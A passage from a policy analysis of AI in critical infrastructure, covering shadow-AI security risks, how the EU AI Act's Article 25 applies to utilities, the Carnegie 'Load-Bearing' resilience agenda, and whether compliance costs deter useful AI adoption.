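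They identify three ways this weakens security. Staff paste internal information into outside services, taking it past the company's defences. Software the company has already approved gains AI features that nobody has assessed. And because these tools leave few records, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how someone reached a decision. *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning in September 2026, mainly about exposed company data.

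Most of this use is not strictly a coverage gap, because a leaked document or a badly written report doesn't interrupt a service. The interviewees reported no major incidents. Such use could become a gap if an administrator pasted AI-written commands into a live control system, or if an engineer in an emergency asked a chatbot which valve to close.

The EU's AI Act fits such cases badly. A company that sells a general chatbot usually doesn't intend it as a safety component. Under Article 25, a designated utility might in theory become the provider of a high-risk system because one engineer relied on a chatbot during a night shift. It is hard to see how the utility could meet the technical requirements for a model it didn't build and can't inspect. Designating more operators would not solve this, because those already designated have the same problem.

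### Carnegie's agenda for resilience

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Load-Bearing* on 3 December 2026. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming part of how American infrastructure works faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

Their main concern is that AI needs power, water and telecommunications while the companies that supply these increasingly need AI, so a failure in either can spread to the other. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems that they still struggle with. When a water utility's AI controller fails, "pipes run dry", whereas a failure in a bank's AI model may only give a customer an unnecessary fraud alert.

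They propose that AI in infrastructure follow established practices for introducing risky technology, starting now, before changes become too expensive. They argue that current investment is large enough to cover the cost. A fallback is cheaper to build in at the start. A utility that installs an AI controller this year still employs people who know how to run the pumps without it, but in ten years it may have to train new operators from scratch.

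Little of this advice depends on a government list. Pendleton and colleagues address it to every branch of federal and state government, as well as companies and non-governmental organisations, so an operator could follow it without being designated. A utility with 9,000 customers could adopt it as readily as one with a million. As with all voluntary guidance in the United States, the operators that most need it may be the least likely to act on it. If Congress or a state made the practices compulsory, it would have to decide who must follow them, which would bring back sectors, thresholds or lists.

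They also predict harm more than they document it. The comparison with the internet is plausible, and Crichton and colleagues drew it too, but connecting utilities to networks also brought remote monitoring and faster repairs that few operators would now give up.

### Would wider coverage slow useful AI?

Critics of wide coverage argue that its cost would keep operators from adopting AI that makes services safer. That harm would be hard to see, because incident reports don't cover systems that operators chose not to buy.

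The appliedAI Institute quotes a 2021 estimate, prepared for the European Commission, that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one high-risk product. That is a much heavier burden for a startup than for a multinational that sells to hundreds of utilities. The estimate predates the final text of the Act and the 2026 amendments, so the real cost could be quite different.

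The evidence that cost already deters anyone is weaker. The appliedAI Initiative reported in 2023 that, according to vendors, customers were very reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk, but this feedback came from an industry that wanted lighter rules. Funding data show no such effect. German startups with high-risk products had raised €7.16 million on average, compared with €5.66 million for those with low-risk products. The appliedAI Institute cautions that this comparison is only descriptive. The data are from July 2024, just before the Act came into force, and a few very large investments raise the averages.

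Operators can also be cautious without regulation. The 2024 workshop report attributed the limited use of AI in control systems partly to fear of errors, although no American rule then required human oversight of such AI. A clear oversight requirement could encourage some purchases, because utility managers would have one less reason to refuse if they knew that every product had a working off switch.

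Much of the deterrent effect in the 2023 study came from uncertainty, since companies unsure of a system's class were expected to treat it as high-risk. A narrow rule with vague boundaries can therefore discourage buyers as much as a broad, clear one. The cost estimates also cover all the high-risk requirements, including documentation, data governance and quality management. There seems to be no public estimate for an override and a practised fallback plan alone, and a legislator would need one to decide whether the valley's water works could afford them.
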